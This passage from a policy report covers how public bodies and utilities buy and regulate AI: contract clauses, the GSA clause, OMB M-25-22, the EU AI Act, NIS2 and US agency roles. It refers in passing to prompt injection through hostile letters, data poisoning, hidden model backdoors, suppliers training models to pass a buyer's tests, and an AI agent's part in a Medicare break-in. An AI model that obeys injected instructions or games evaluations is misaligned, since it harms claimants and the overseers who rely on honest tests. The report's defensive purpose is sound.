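If the contract requires that none of 300 hostile letters succeed, an assistant that is vulnerable to 1% of such letters would rarely pass, but one that is vulnerable to 0.1% would still fail about one time in four. A supplier may raise its price to cover that risk. The office could agree in advance that one successful letter leads to a second test with new letters instead of rejection.

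#### A flawed component

> The Supplier shall give the Buyer a machine-readable list of every model, dataset, software package and outside service in the product, and shall update it within two working days of any change. If the Supplier learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a listed component, it shall tell the Buyer within 24 hours. Within three days it shall fix the flaw or take the component out of service.

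A three-day deadline matches the shortest one in CISA's patching directive for federal agencies. A department whose contractor had built a chatbot with Langflow would have learned from the component list that it had Langflow. A waterworks would need different contract wording, because taking a component out of service without warning could be dangerous.

#### A change of model

> The Supplier shall give the Buyer access to any replacement model, configured as it would be for live use, for at least 30 days while the current model stays in service. The Supplier shall not switch the live service to the replacement until the Buyer confirms in writing that it has passed the Buyer's tests. If the Buyer reports a serious fault after the switch, the Supplier shall restore the earlier model within one day.

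This clause conflicts with the previous one, because a supplier cannot both fix a flaw in three days and wait 30 days before changing the model. The contract should let the supplier make an urgent security fix at once if it tells the office the same day and the office can test the result afterwards. The supplier may also rent the model from a developer that retires old versions on its own schedule. In that case the supplier cannot promise to keep the current model, and the office should use the tender question to find this out before anyone signs.

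### What to demand from industrial suppliers

Because some industrial equipment has AI built in, a waterworks can acquire AI when it only meant to buy a pump controller. In their December 2025 principles for operational technology, CISA and its partners tell operators to demand transparency and control from these vendors. They list six demands:

1. The contract should oblige the vendor to give explicit details of the product's AI features.
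2. The vendor should explain how AI is built into the product, for example with a software bill of materials, and say where the models run.
3. The vendor should disclose any sign that the AI could give improper advice or take inappropriate action, in addition to reporting ordinary vulnerabilities.
4. A data policy should specify where operational data is kept, how it travels, and how the vendor encrypts and stores it. The operator can use the policy to stop the vendor from training AI on the data.
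5. The operator should ask whether the product can work on site, or without constant access to the internet or the vendor's cloud.
6. The contract should state when AI features can be switched on or off, and give the operator control of the switch.

The third demand needs a threshold for notice. Any LLM can give improper advice, so a vendor could read the wording as requiring constant notices or none at all. The waterworks could ask for notice of any output that might injure someone, damage equipment or interrupt supply.

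The agencies are concerned about more than trade secrets. A pressure or flow reading normally loses its value quickly, but a model trained on such readings may retain them in statistical form for much longer. Network diagrams, logic diagrams and equipment lists stay useful to an attacker for years. The agencies also warn that a foreign vendor may have to obey its own government's orders, even against the operator's interests. A data policy cannot prevent that, so the operator should decide which data the vendor needs before negotiating how the vendor may use it.

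The last two demands are easy to test. Before accepting a controller, the waterworks can disconnect it from the internet for a week and see whether it still runs the pump. It can then switch off the AI and check that the pump keeps running on conventional control. It should also watch the network traffic during this test, because a switch that only hides a feature from the screen may leave data flowing to the vendor. The waterworks also needs to know who else can operate the switch, since a vendor that can turn the AI back on remotely has a path into the plant.

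### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials normally lists the producer, name, version and cryptographic hash of each component in a product, and it shows which components depend on others. When someone discovers a flaw in a package, a program can search these lists to find every product that contains the package.

CISA's position is that AI systems are software, so the minimum contents of the list are the same. The Cybersecurity Working Group of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, has discussed what else a list for AI could include, in *A Shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*. The reason for adding more is that two models can run on identical software and behave quite differently because of their training. For the benefits office's new assistant, a fuller list might look like this:

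| Component | Ordinary details | Useful additions for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Producer, name, version, hash | The model it was adapted from, and who adapted it |
| Training data | Often missing | Where each dataset came from, when, and who labelled it |
| Serving software | Producer, version, dependencies | Which models it loads |
| Retrieval software | Producer, version, dependencies | The model that builds the search index |
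| Outside services | Often missing | Which company runs the model, and in which country |

#### What the list cannot show

A product can be dangerous even if the list of its components is complete and accurate. The list might include a dataset of billions of web pages without showing that 250 of them were poisoned. It can also give the correct name, version and hash of a model that has a backdoor. Prompt injection exploits the way LLMs work, so no single entry on the list would be at fault.

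The list also doesn't show how the supplier has set the product up. The office can use an entry such as "Langflow 1.9.0" to look up flaws, but not to find out whether the server is reachable from the internet or what the assistant's key can do. It needs its own table of parts and permissions for that.

Checking the list is harder when the supplier hosts the model. The office can compute the hash of a file on its own server, but it has to rely on the supplier to say which weights are running in the supplier's data centre. The office's weekly test letters may show that the model has changed, but not what it has changed to.

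### The US memorandum on buying AI

OMB's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), sets rules for federal agencies that buy AI. The memorandum, dated 3 April 2025, applies to contracts from tenders issued on or after 30 September 2025 and to later renewals of older contracts. It was still in use in 2026, when the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, cited it in a draft contract clause.

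Several of its rules are mandatory. Contracts must permanently bar the supplier from using an agency's non-public data, or the system's outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. They must also include terms that make it easier to change suppliers and let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter. An agency that does its own evaluation has to use data it has defined itself, which the supplier should not be able to access. Otherwise, in a security test, the supplier could train the model to recognise the office's hostile letters but few others.

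The memorandum is weaker on changes to a product. It only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the supplier restore the old version if the new one falls short. It asks agencies only to consider requiring notice before a supplier adds new AI features. An agency could follow the memorandum and still have no protection if its supplier suddenly changed the model.

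The memorandum also exempts AI embedded in common commercial products, such as a word processor that suggests text. An agency has to consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. Both are often true of office software, the kind of product in which EchoLeak exposed confidential documents. The memorandum does not cover AI for national security systems or the intelligence agencies either.

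### GSA's contract clause

GSA has gone further by writing a standard clause. It published a draft on 6 March 2026 and a revised draft on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The final version came out at the end of September and became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which departs from its usual regulations and serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

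The clause applies when the government buys an LLM, a chatbot, an agent, or a document tool in which an LLM is a material feature, and government data passes through the product. It therefore covers some office software that M-25-22 leaves out. It overrides conflicting terms of service, including click-through terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Suppliers must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

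The government can run automated assessments of the model and suspend its use at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. If the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failings, the supplier is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the order's value. This clause covers only decommissioning, so a buyer that wants compensation for diverted payments or stolen files needs a separate term.

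#### The wording of the March draft

The final clause has replaced GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but the draft is still a useful source of contract wording. It would have required suppliers to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to a new model alongside the old one, for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. It would also have required systems that retrieve documents to show their sources, with links and relevant excerpts. Investigators could have used these records to see which documents a system had retrieved before it did something harmful.

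The draft also required suppliers to keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days "from a security incident". OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare break-in 83 days after it happened. With a delay like that, a supplier could have met the minimum and deleted its logs a week after the victim first heard of the attack. Counting the 90 days from the day the buyer receives the report would be safer.

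Suppliers also had seven days from identifying a change that made the model less safe or less accurate to report it, and the final clause keeps a seven-day limit. If 2,000 claimants use the assistant each day, a weakened model could handle 14,000 conversations before the supplier had to tell the office, and more if the supplier was slow to notice the change. Access to the new model beforehand is better protection than notice afterwards. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy GSA's combination of notice, access to the successor model and tests by the buyer.

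The March draft covers data far more thoroughly than attacks through data, and it never mentions prompt injection, data poisoning or agent permissions. A supplier could have met every term and still delivered an assistant that redirected payments when a letter contained instructions to do so. A federal buyer should therefore add requirements from its own attack surface map to the standard clause.

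#### Reactions to the final clause

Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, called the final version a significant improvement for protecting government data. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed tests for bias but objected to tests for "unsolicited ideological content" because people could disagree about what counts as ideological.

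McSherry's concern is political, but vague criteria also cause practical problems in contracts. A supplier cannot prepare for a test it does not understand, and a buyer that suspends a system on unclear grounds may face a dispute. A specific criterion, such as "The assistant's key cannot change a payment account", leaves much less room for disagreement.

### Cloud authorisation and defence contracts

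Most LLMs that agencies rent run in the cloud. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services, using controls from SP 800-53, so that many agencies can reuse one assessment. This saves a small agency a lot of work.

A FedRAMP authorisation applies to the supplier's service. It does not show whether the benefits office's retrieval store contains passwords or whether its assistant has too many permissions. M-25-22 separately requires an agency official to authorise an AI system before the agency puts it into operation, and that official needs the office's own map as well as the supplier's paperwork.

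Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Department of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, and to build that framework into its procurement rules. The framework must address supply chain risks, tampering, data poisoning and the theft of AI systems, which makes it closer to an attack surface map than GSA's clause is. But the section applies to the department, so a supplier has new duties only once they appear in procurement rules or in its own contract.

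### The EU's model clauses

A network of European public buyers, supported by the European Commission, has written model contractual clauses for AI. The March 2025 edition has a full version for systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for other systems. Public bodies can choose whether to use the clauses.

The clauses form an annex to a contract. They leave out payment, acceptance and liability, which the buyer has to settle elsewhere. This gap matters for security because a promise that a system will withstand attacks means little without a test to check it and a consequence for failing. The full version of the clauses covers accuracy, robustness and cyber security, but leaves the parties to fill in the specific measures. The benefits office could include its limit on payment accounts among those measures and put its test letters in the main contract.

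### When the buyer has little power

Contract terms help only if suppliers agree to them. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that several parts of GSA's final clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market. The concern is reasonable, even though sellers have an interest in raising it. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so a buyer that loses two of them has few alternatives.

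Although GSA buys for the whole federal government, it still made concessions between March and September, such as capping liability and narrowing the duties it passes on to subcontractors. A town that spends $20,000 a year on a chatbot has far less influence and may be offered only standard click-through terms.

Buying jointly is the most direct remedy. GSA's March draft defined "Government" as anyone who may buy through GSA under two sections of US law, one of which lets state and local governments buy information technology through GSA contracts. A town that bought this way could get terms it would never get by itself. Towns can also copy published clauses, but they cannot use the collection of tools and contract language that M-25-22 ordered, which is open only to the federal executive branch.

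Joint purchasing concentrates risk because many public bodies end up with the same supplier. NCSC-IE warns that an attack on one provider of real-time data to AI systems could disrupt several public services at once. A group of towns could reduce this risk by approving two or three suppliers and requiring each to export data in a standard format, so that a town could switch if its supplier failed.

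#### Certification and approved lists

A certificate lets a small buyer rely on an assessor's work. NCSC-IE recommends CyFun, a tiered security framework based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and expects certification against it to be available in Ireland in 2027. ETSI's standard for AI, EN 304 223, could serve a similar purpose once assessors can check products against it. Approved lists, such as FedRAMP's list of authorised cloud services, save buyers even more effort.

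AI products change often, so a buyer should ask which version the assessor examined, whether the certificate covers the product or only the company behind it, and what would make it lapse. Lists can also favour large suppliers that can afford the assessment, which would worsen the shortage of suppliers.

#### Cost

The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, asked GSA to phase in the clause and reduce the burden of complying. Evaluations also take up buyers' time. If a town has four AI products, the model in each one changes three times a year, and each change takes five working days to evaluate, the town needs 60 days of staff time a year, more than a quarter of a full-time job.

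The town should therefore focus its effort where an attack could do the most harm. A chatbot that can change a benefit payment justifies the full set of tests, while one that gives the library's opening hours needs little beyond a ban on training with users' questions and a way to switch it off.

#### Paper compliance

GSA's final clause lets a contractor show compliance by passing the terms on to its subcontractors, collecting their written assurances and documenting its own checks. A contractor could do all three and still run an unpatched server. These documents help establish who is responsible after an attack, but a buyer that wants to prevent one should tie payment to test results and repeat the tests after delivery.

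The developer of an open model that anyone can download has no contract with the office that uses it, and PSC called the duty to pass terms on to developers of open-weight models unworkable. GSA's final clause exempts contractors from passing on rules about foreign control when a model's data, code and weights are all published, but not when only the weights are. Someone with a contract must still be responsible for an open model, so if a supplier adapts one for the office, the contract should make that supplier responsible for checking it.

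#### Secrecy about models

Developers treat training data and methods as trade secrets. The June draft already allowed suppliers to withhold trade secrets from their documentation, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). This matters little for many threats, because the office can send hostile letters to an assistant and check its permissions without knowing how the model was trained.

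Testing the model from outside is much less effective against a backdoor, because the office would have to guess the trigger. An independent assessor could inspect the training records under a confidentiality agreement but could not rule out a backdoor, so the office still has to limit what the model can do.

Limiting the assistant's access is the best option for a town whose supplier refuses every change to the contract. The town still decides which documents to put in the retrieval store, which systems to connect and what the assistant's key permits. It can withhold access to the payment system without the supplier's agreement.

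## Laws and national policy for critical infrastructure

A town whose supplier rejects every contract term may still get some protection from laws that bind the supplier directly. Guidance on AI security is binding only when a law, regulator or contract requires an organisation to follow it and someone can penalise that organisation for failing to do so. For example, a water company can ignore the ETSI standard until its regulator or a contract requires compliance. The EU has created more of these binding duties for AI than the United States, which relies mainly on voluntary guidance.

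### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security, and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Suppliers must state a system's accuracy in the instructions that come with it. Robustness covers errors and faults, and may require backups or fail-safe plans. For cyber security, systems must withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance.

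The article lists attacks that suppliers must address where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Prompt injection is not on the list, although a regulator could treat it as an input designed to cause mistakes. The Act sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so two assessors could disagree about what is appropriate. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail.

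#### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. For critical infrastructure, it covers AI intended as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Broadly, a safety component performs a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails.

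The European Commission has drafted guidelines with examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. In its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald describes the category as narrow because a system has to meet several conditions at once to qualify. A model that plans pumping to save electricity may therefore fall outside the category even though an attacker could use it to disrupt supply.

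#### The postponed dates

The high-risk rules for critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards were late. The proposal led to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, follow on 2 August 2028. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service, shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

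The 2024 text exempted high-risk systems already in use when the rules began to apply, unless their design later changed significantly. It gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. This creates an incentive to install systems early and avoid significant design changes, which is bad for security if operators also put off improvements.

### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

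The NIS2 Directive covers whole organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health, water and central government, whether or not they use AI. In most sectors it applies to organisations with at least 50 employees, or with turnover and assets above €10 million. They must manage security risks, including those from suppliers, with measures that cover access control, backups, staff training and the handling of incidents and vulnerabilities. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be held liable if the organisation breaches the rules.

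After a significant incident, the organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report a month after that. The largest operators in the most critical sectors face maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether to allow fines on public administrations.

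A directive needs national legislation before it binds an operator. EU countries had until October 2024 to pass theirs, but in June 2026 NCSC-IE still described Ireland's as forthcoming. An Irish water company could therefore put off meeting the directive's requirements without facing a penalty under it.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU. They will have to design products securely, keep a software bill of materials and fix vulnerabilities, usually for at least five years. Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers who learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their products have had to report it within 24 hours and also tell affected users. The law therefore gives a small utility some of the warning that the benefits office had to negotiate in its contract.

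### One water company under three laws

Suppose a water company in the EU has 300 employees and supplies a city. It buys a model that monitors pipe pressure and closes valves when a main is about to burst, and runs it on a controller from another manufacturer. The AI Act's recitals, which explain its articles, give water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component, so the model is probably high-risk.

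| Point | Who has the duty | Duty | Law and start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing the model | The model's supplier | Make it withstand poisoning and other attacks | AI Act, 2 December 2027 |
| Selling the controller | The manufacturer | Design it securely and provide security updates | Cyber Resilience Act, 11 December 2027 |
| Buying and running both | The water company | Manage the security risks, including those from suppliers | NIS2, once national law applies |
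| Using the model | The water company | Assign trained people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months | AI Act, 2 December 2027 |
| Attackers exploit a flaw in the controller | The manufacturer | Report it within 24 hours | Cyber Resilience Act, 11 September 2026 |
| The attack disrupts supply | The water company | Report it within 24 hours, 72 hours and about a month | NIS2, once national law applies |

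If the company built the model itself, it would have the supplier's duties as well as its own.

Suppose that in 2028 an attacker falsifies the pressure readings, the model closes the wrong valves, and 20,000 homes lose water. If staff realise at 6am on Monday that the attack is serious, they have until 6am on Tuesday to send the early warning and until 6am on Thursday to send the fuller notification. If the attacker got in through an unknown flaw in the controller, the manufacturer has to send a separate report. A leak of customers' personal data could require another report to the data protection authority, usually within 72 hours.

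Under the AI Act, the supplier may have to file a fourth report. It must report serious incidents, within two days if they seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. This disruption probably isn't irreversible, because the company restores the water on Tuesday, but serious harm to someone's health or property would require a report within a longer period. Staff would have to make these distinctions while trying to open the valves. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single portal for several kinds of incident report, which would reduce the paperwork but not the number of legal tests.

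The laws overlap more helpfully on design. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets the Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the cyber security part of Article 15 of the AI Act, so a supplier can avoid proving the same thing twice. But a general product assessment could miss attacks that work through data, so the assessor needs to test for those as well.

#### What falls between the laws

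The law leaves a less obvious gap around the company's AI-based intrusion detector. The AI Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cyber security from the safety category, so Article 15 doesn't apply to the detector. Yet poisoned training data badly weakened some detectors of this kind in the tests on the SWaT water plant. NIS2 still requires the company to manage the risk, but it doesn't require testing for poisoning.

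NIS2 would usually not cover a village supplier with 12 employees. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to free software that nobody supplies commercially, so an operator that downloads an open model may have no manufacturer to hold responsible.

In the EU, Annex III covers AI used to decide whether people are eligible for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An assistant that changes the bank account receiving a payment does none of these things, so an EU counterpart of the benefits office might not have to treat it as high-risk. Article 15 would then not cover the top-ranked path on the office's map, leaving only general duties under NIS2 and data protection law.

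For each system, the company's attack surface map should record the intended purpose, which the legal category depends on, and what the system can access, which matters to an attacker. The company should protect a dangerous system even if it is not legally classified as high-risk.

### Who is responsible in the United States

American infrastructure operators get plenty of security advice, but their legal obligations depend on their sector. Companies on the main electricity grid must follow security standards, and pipeline operators have had to follow federal security directives since a ransomware attack shut the Colonial Pipeline in 2021. Water utilities serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to their computer systems, every five years, but the law requiring this sets no minimum security controls.

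In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cyber security during their regular inspections of water systems. Three states sued, water industry associations joined them, and the agency withdrew the instruction the same year. The nine agencies' principles on AI in operational technology are therefore voluntary for US water utilities.

#### The June order

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required CISA to issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies within 30 days, which led to the patching directive. For private operators, the order instead offers voluntary cooperation through a clearinghouse that finds and checks software vulnerabilities and coordinates patches.

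The Treasury Secretary leads the formation of the clearinghouse, and participants also include the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. In July the White House announced a group through which AI developers and essential service providers would share vulnerabilities found by advanced models, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

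The order also created a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The section that creates this arrangement cannot be used to make licences compulsory for new models. Early access could help defenders find flaws in a utility's software before criminals do, but the utility benefits only if it installs the patches.

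| Body | Its part in AI security | What it can require of a private water utility |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Gives advice and services, and orders federal civilian agencies to fix flaws | Almost nothing, until its incident reporting rule applies |
| EPA | Leads federal work on the water sector | A risk assessment, if the utility is large enough |
| Treasury | Leads the formation of the clearinghouse | Nothing, since participation is voluntary |
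| NSA | Decides which models count as "covered frontier models" | Nothing |
| White House task force | Coordinates policy and contacts with industry | Nothing |

The incident reporting rule comes from a 2022 law that will require operators to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. Officials were still describing changes to the rule as forthcoming in the first half of 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *White House, CISA Preview Cyber Strategy, CIRCIA Update & AI Security Initiatives*.

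#### The task force and CISA's absence

On 4 October, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force meant to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). At about the same time, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

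The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending around mid-February 2027, for answering its main policy questions. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and one of the report's three subjects is cyber security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The report could revive some of the work that stopped when the sector risk assessments lapsed, but Gold does not say whether it will rank individual sectors or attack paths.

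On 12 November, task force members discussed how to get critical sectors to report attacks that use AI, and how operators could disclose vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. The second problem was urgent because a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats was due to expire in December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). Without that protection, a utility's lawyers might advise it not to share information about an attack, and other utilities would then miss the warning.

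CISA has worked with infrastructure operators for years, but it was missing from public discussions of the White House's AI task force in early November. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could stumble without the agency. CISA may still be involved behind the scenes, but in May, sources in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) had already described it as playing a secondary role in the response to AI hacking threats. CISA still produces technical advice, and in October it joined other federal agencies in issuing voluntary security guidance for companies that develop frontier AI (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

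In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) presented the administration's work as a coordinated effort that includes modernising federal systems. But an operator that needs help outside business hours cares more about which office will respond, and the division of work in 2026 made that harder to know.

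#### Fewer services, new priorities

The June order called for CISA to expand security services and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools. Three months later the agency was withdrawing services from infrastructure operators, including the six free assessments. CISA blamed its workload, while *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) linked the decision to budget cuts. The two explanations are compatible, since an agency with less money has fewer staff. An internal memo from November 2025, quoted by the Daily Herald, put vacancies at about 40% across key mission areas.

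A year later, acting director Nick Andersen set out CISA's goals for the 2027 fiscal year in a 2 November memo. *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency will concentrate on risky dependencies between types of infrastructure, disrupting major cyber threats and reducing vulnerabilities that affect many organisations. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the guidance also specifies what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond.

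The focus on dependencies makes sense for AI because many utilities may rent the same few models from the same cloud companies, a risk that a single utility would struggle to see from its own map. But CISA has to learn about these dependencies from operators, and each free assessment was also a chance to find out what an operator was running. Ending the assessments could leave the agency with less of the information it needs for its new priorities.

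*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that calls for making the AI industry a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. AI companies would gain access to federal services and tools. The designation might protect public bodies that depend on those companies' models, but it would also add to CISA's workload and, with the agency's present staffing, could divert attention from the waterworks.

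### The UK and Australia

Britain and Australia both have binding security laws for critical infrastructure and mostly voluntary guidance on AI. The table compares how quickly a large water supplier has to report a serious cyber incident.

| Place | Deadline after becoming aware | Which suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification | Most with at least 50 employees |
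| UK | 72 hours under the 2018 regulations | Those serving at least 200,000 people |
| Australia | 12 hours if the impact is significant, 72 hours for lesser incidents | Those with at least 100,000 connections |
| US | 72 hours under the planned CISA rule | Depends on the final rule |

The British government introduced a bill in November 2025 that would require an early warning of incidents within 24 hours and extend the rules to data centres and important suppliers. The government's code of practice for AI security is still voluntary, although it led to a European standard.

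Australia decided in December 2025 to regulate AI mainly through existing laws instead of passing a separate AI act. The Medicare break-in exposed a limit of this approach. Australian law could require an infrastructure operator to report an attack within hours, but OpenAI took almost three months to report what its agent had done.

### Binding rules or voluntary guidance

Supporters of binding rules argue that companies will not do enough by themselves. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the Trump administration asking it to mandate federal AI safety standards and independent testing, and to test models more rigorously for security threats (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Their letter is mainly about companies that develop models, not those that use them in a power station.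 But a requirement to test models may be the most useful kind of rule for utilities that cannot inspect the models they rent.

There is also an economic argument for binding rules on operators. Suppose a security measure costs a water company €200,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of a serious contamination from 2% to 1%. The contamination would cost the company €5 million and its customers €50 million. The measure saves the company only €50,000 a year on average, so the company has a financial reason to refuse it. Counting the customers' losses, the measure saves €550,000 a year, well above its cost. A rule can require the company to adopt the measure, and can also protect companies that invest in security from being undercut by competitors that don't.

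The Trump administration makes the opposite case in the June order, which says America has succeeded in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It relies on close cooperation with industry to get secure technology into use quickly. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes a related complaint about Europe in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments are mostly cosmetic and only gain time.

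The strongest practical argument for guidance is that agencies can issue it quickly. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act's duties for infrastructure will arrive more than six years later. The UK's NCSC published interim advice on agents less than a month after the Hugging Face break-in became a concern for security agencies. An agency can also acknowledge uncertainty in its advice and withdraw advice that turns out to be wrong.

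In the example of the water company, the dispute depends on how much the measure reduces the risk of contamination. If it reduced the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, its total benefit would be €55,000 a year, and the rule would force the company to waste most of its €200,000. Nobody has measured how well many AI security controls work, so a detailed rule could easily require the wrong ones. This is a reason to make only well-understood measures compulsory, such as keeping an inventory, limiting permissions, patching and reporting incidents, and to leave newer methods to guidance until there is better evidence.

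Small operators need help applying voluntary guidance. A large bank can hire specialists to do it, but a rural utility with one IT employee may need a visit from a CISA assessor. Without such visits, a voluntary system will probably help the bank far more than the utility. The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, argues in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that cuts to agencies and contradictory aims undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks.

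Industry sometimes supports binding rules. The American Water Works Association joined the court challenge to the EPA's inspection plan, but it supports having the water industry write binding standards under federal oversight, much as the electricity industry does. Engineers who know the equipment would then draft the requirements. They might choose requirements their companies already meet, so the federal regulator would need the expertise to reject weak ones.

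### Do public bodies follow the rules?

Few audits have checked whether public bodies follow security guidance written for AI. Most evidence concerns general cyber security or the broader management of AI.

| Source | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| UK National Audit Office, January 2025 | 58 critical government IT systems, assessed in 2024 | Significant gaps, with several basic controls at a low level of maturity |
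| UK Public Accounts Committee, March 2025 | Transparency records for algorithms | 33 published by January 2025 |
| Australian National Audit Office, February 2025 | 43 AI models in use at the tax office | 74% lacked a completed data ethics assessment |
| NCSC-IE, June 2026 | Survey of 12 people in Irish public bodies, plus interviews | Most had basic policies, but few bodies had monitoring specific to AI |

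The British audit is the best evidence on security because independent assessors examined the systems instead of relying on departments' own accounts. They examined only critical systems, so the results may not hold for ordinary ones. The audit office also reported that departments were using at least 228 outdated systems, and that the government did not know how vulnerable these were to attack. About a third of cyber security posts were vacant or filled by temporary staff. A department with these problems would struggle to test an AI assistant for prompt injection, even if the law required it.

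The count of 33 records is harder to interpret because, without a complete list of systems, nobody could calculate what share of them had a record. The government had made these records compulsory for departments about a year earlier, and the GOV.UK Chat record is a later example. The Australian figure is more informative because it has a known total. It covers only one agency and concerns ethics rather than security, but it shows that an organisation can adopt a rule for its AI and then run most of its models without following it.

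It remains unclear from these cases whether binding rules work better. The British and Australian bodies failed to meet formally compulsory requirements. The US agencies whose risk assessments GAO reviewed had all submitted them under a presidential order, but left out the level of risk. Outside auditors found the shortfall in each case. After December 2027, regulators could produce much better evidence by publishing how many high-risk systems they inspect, how many fail Article 15, and which attacks those failures would have allowed.
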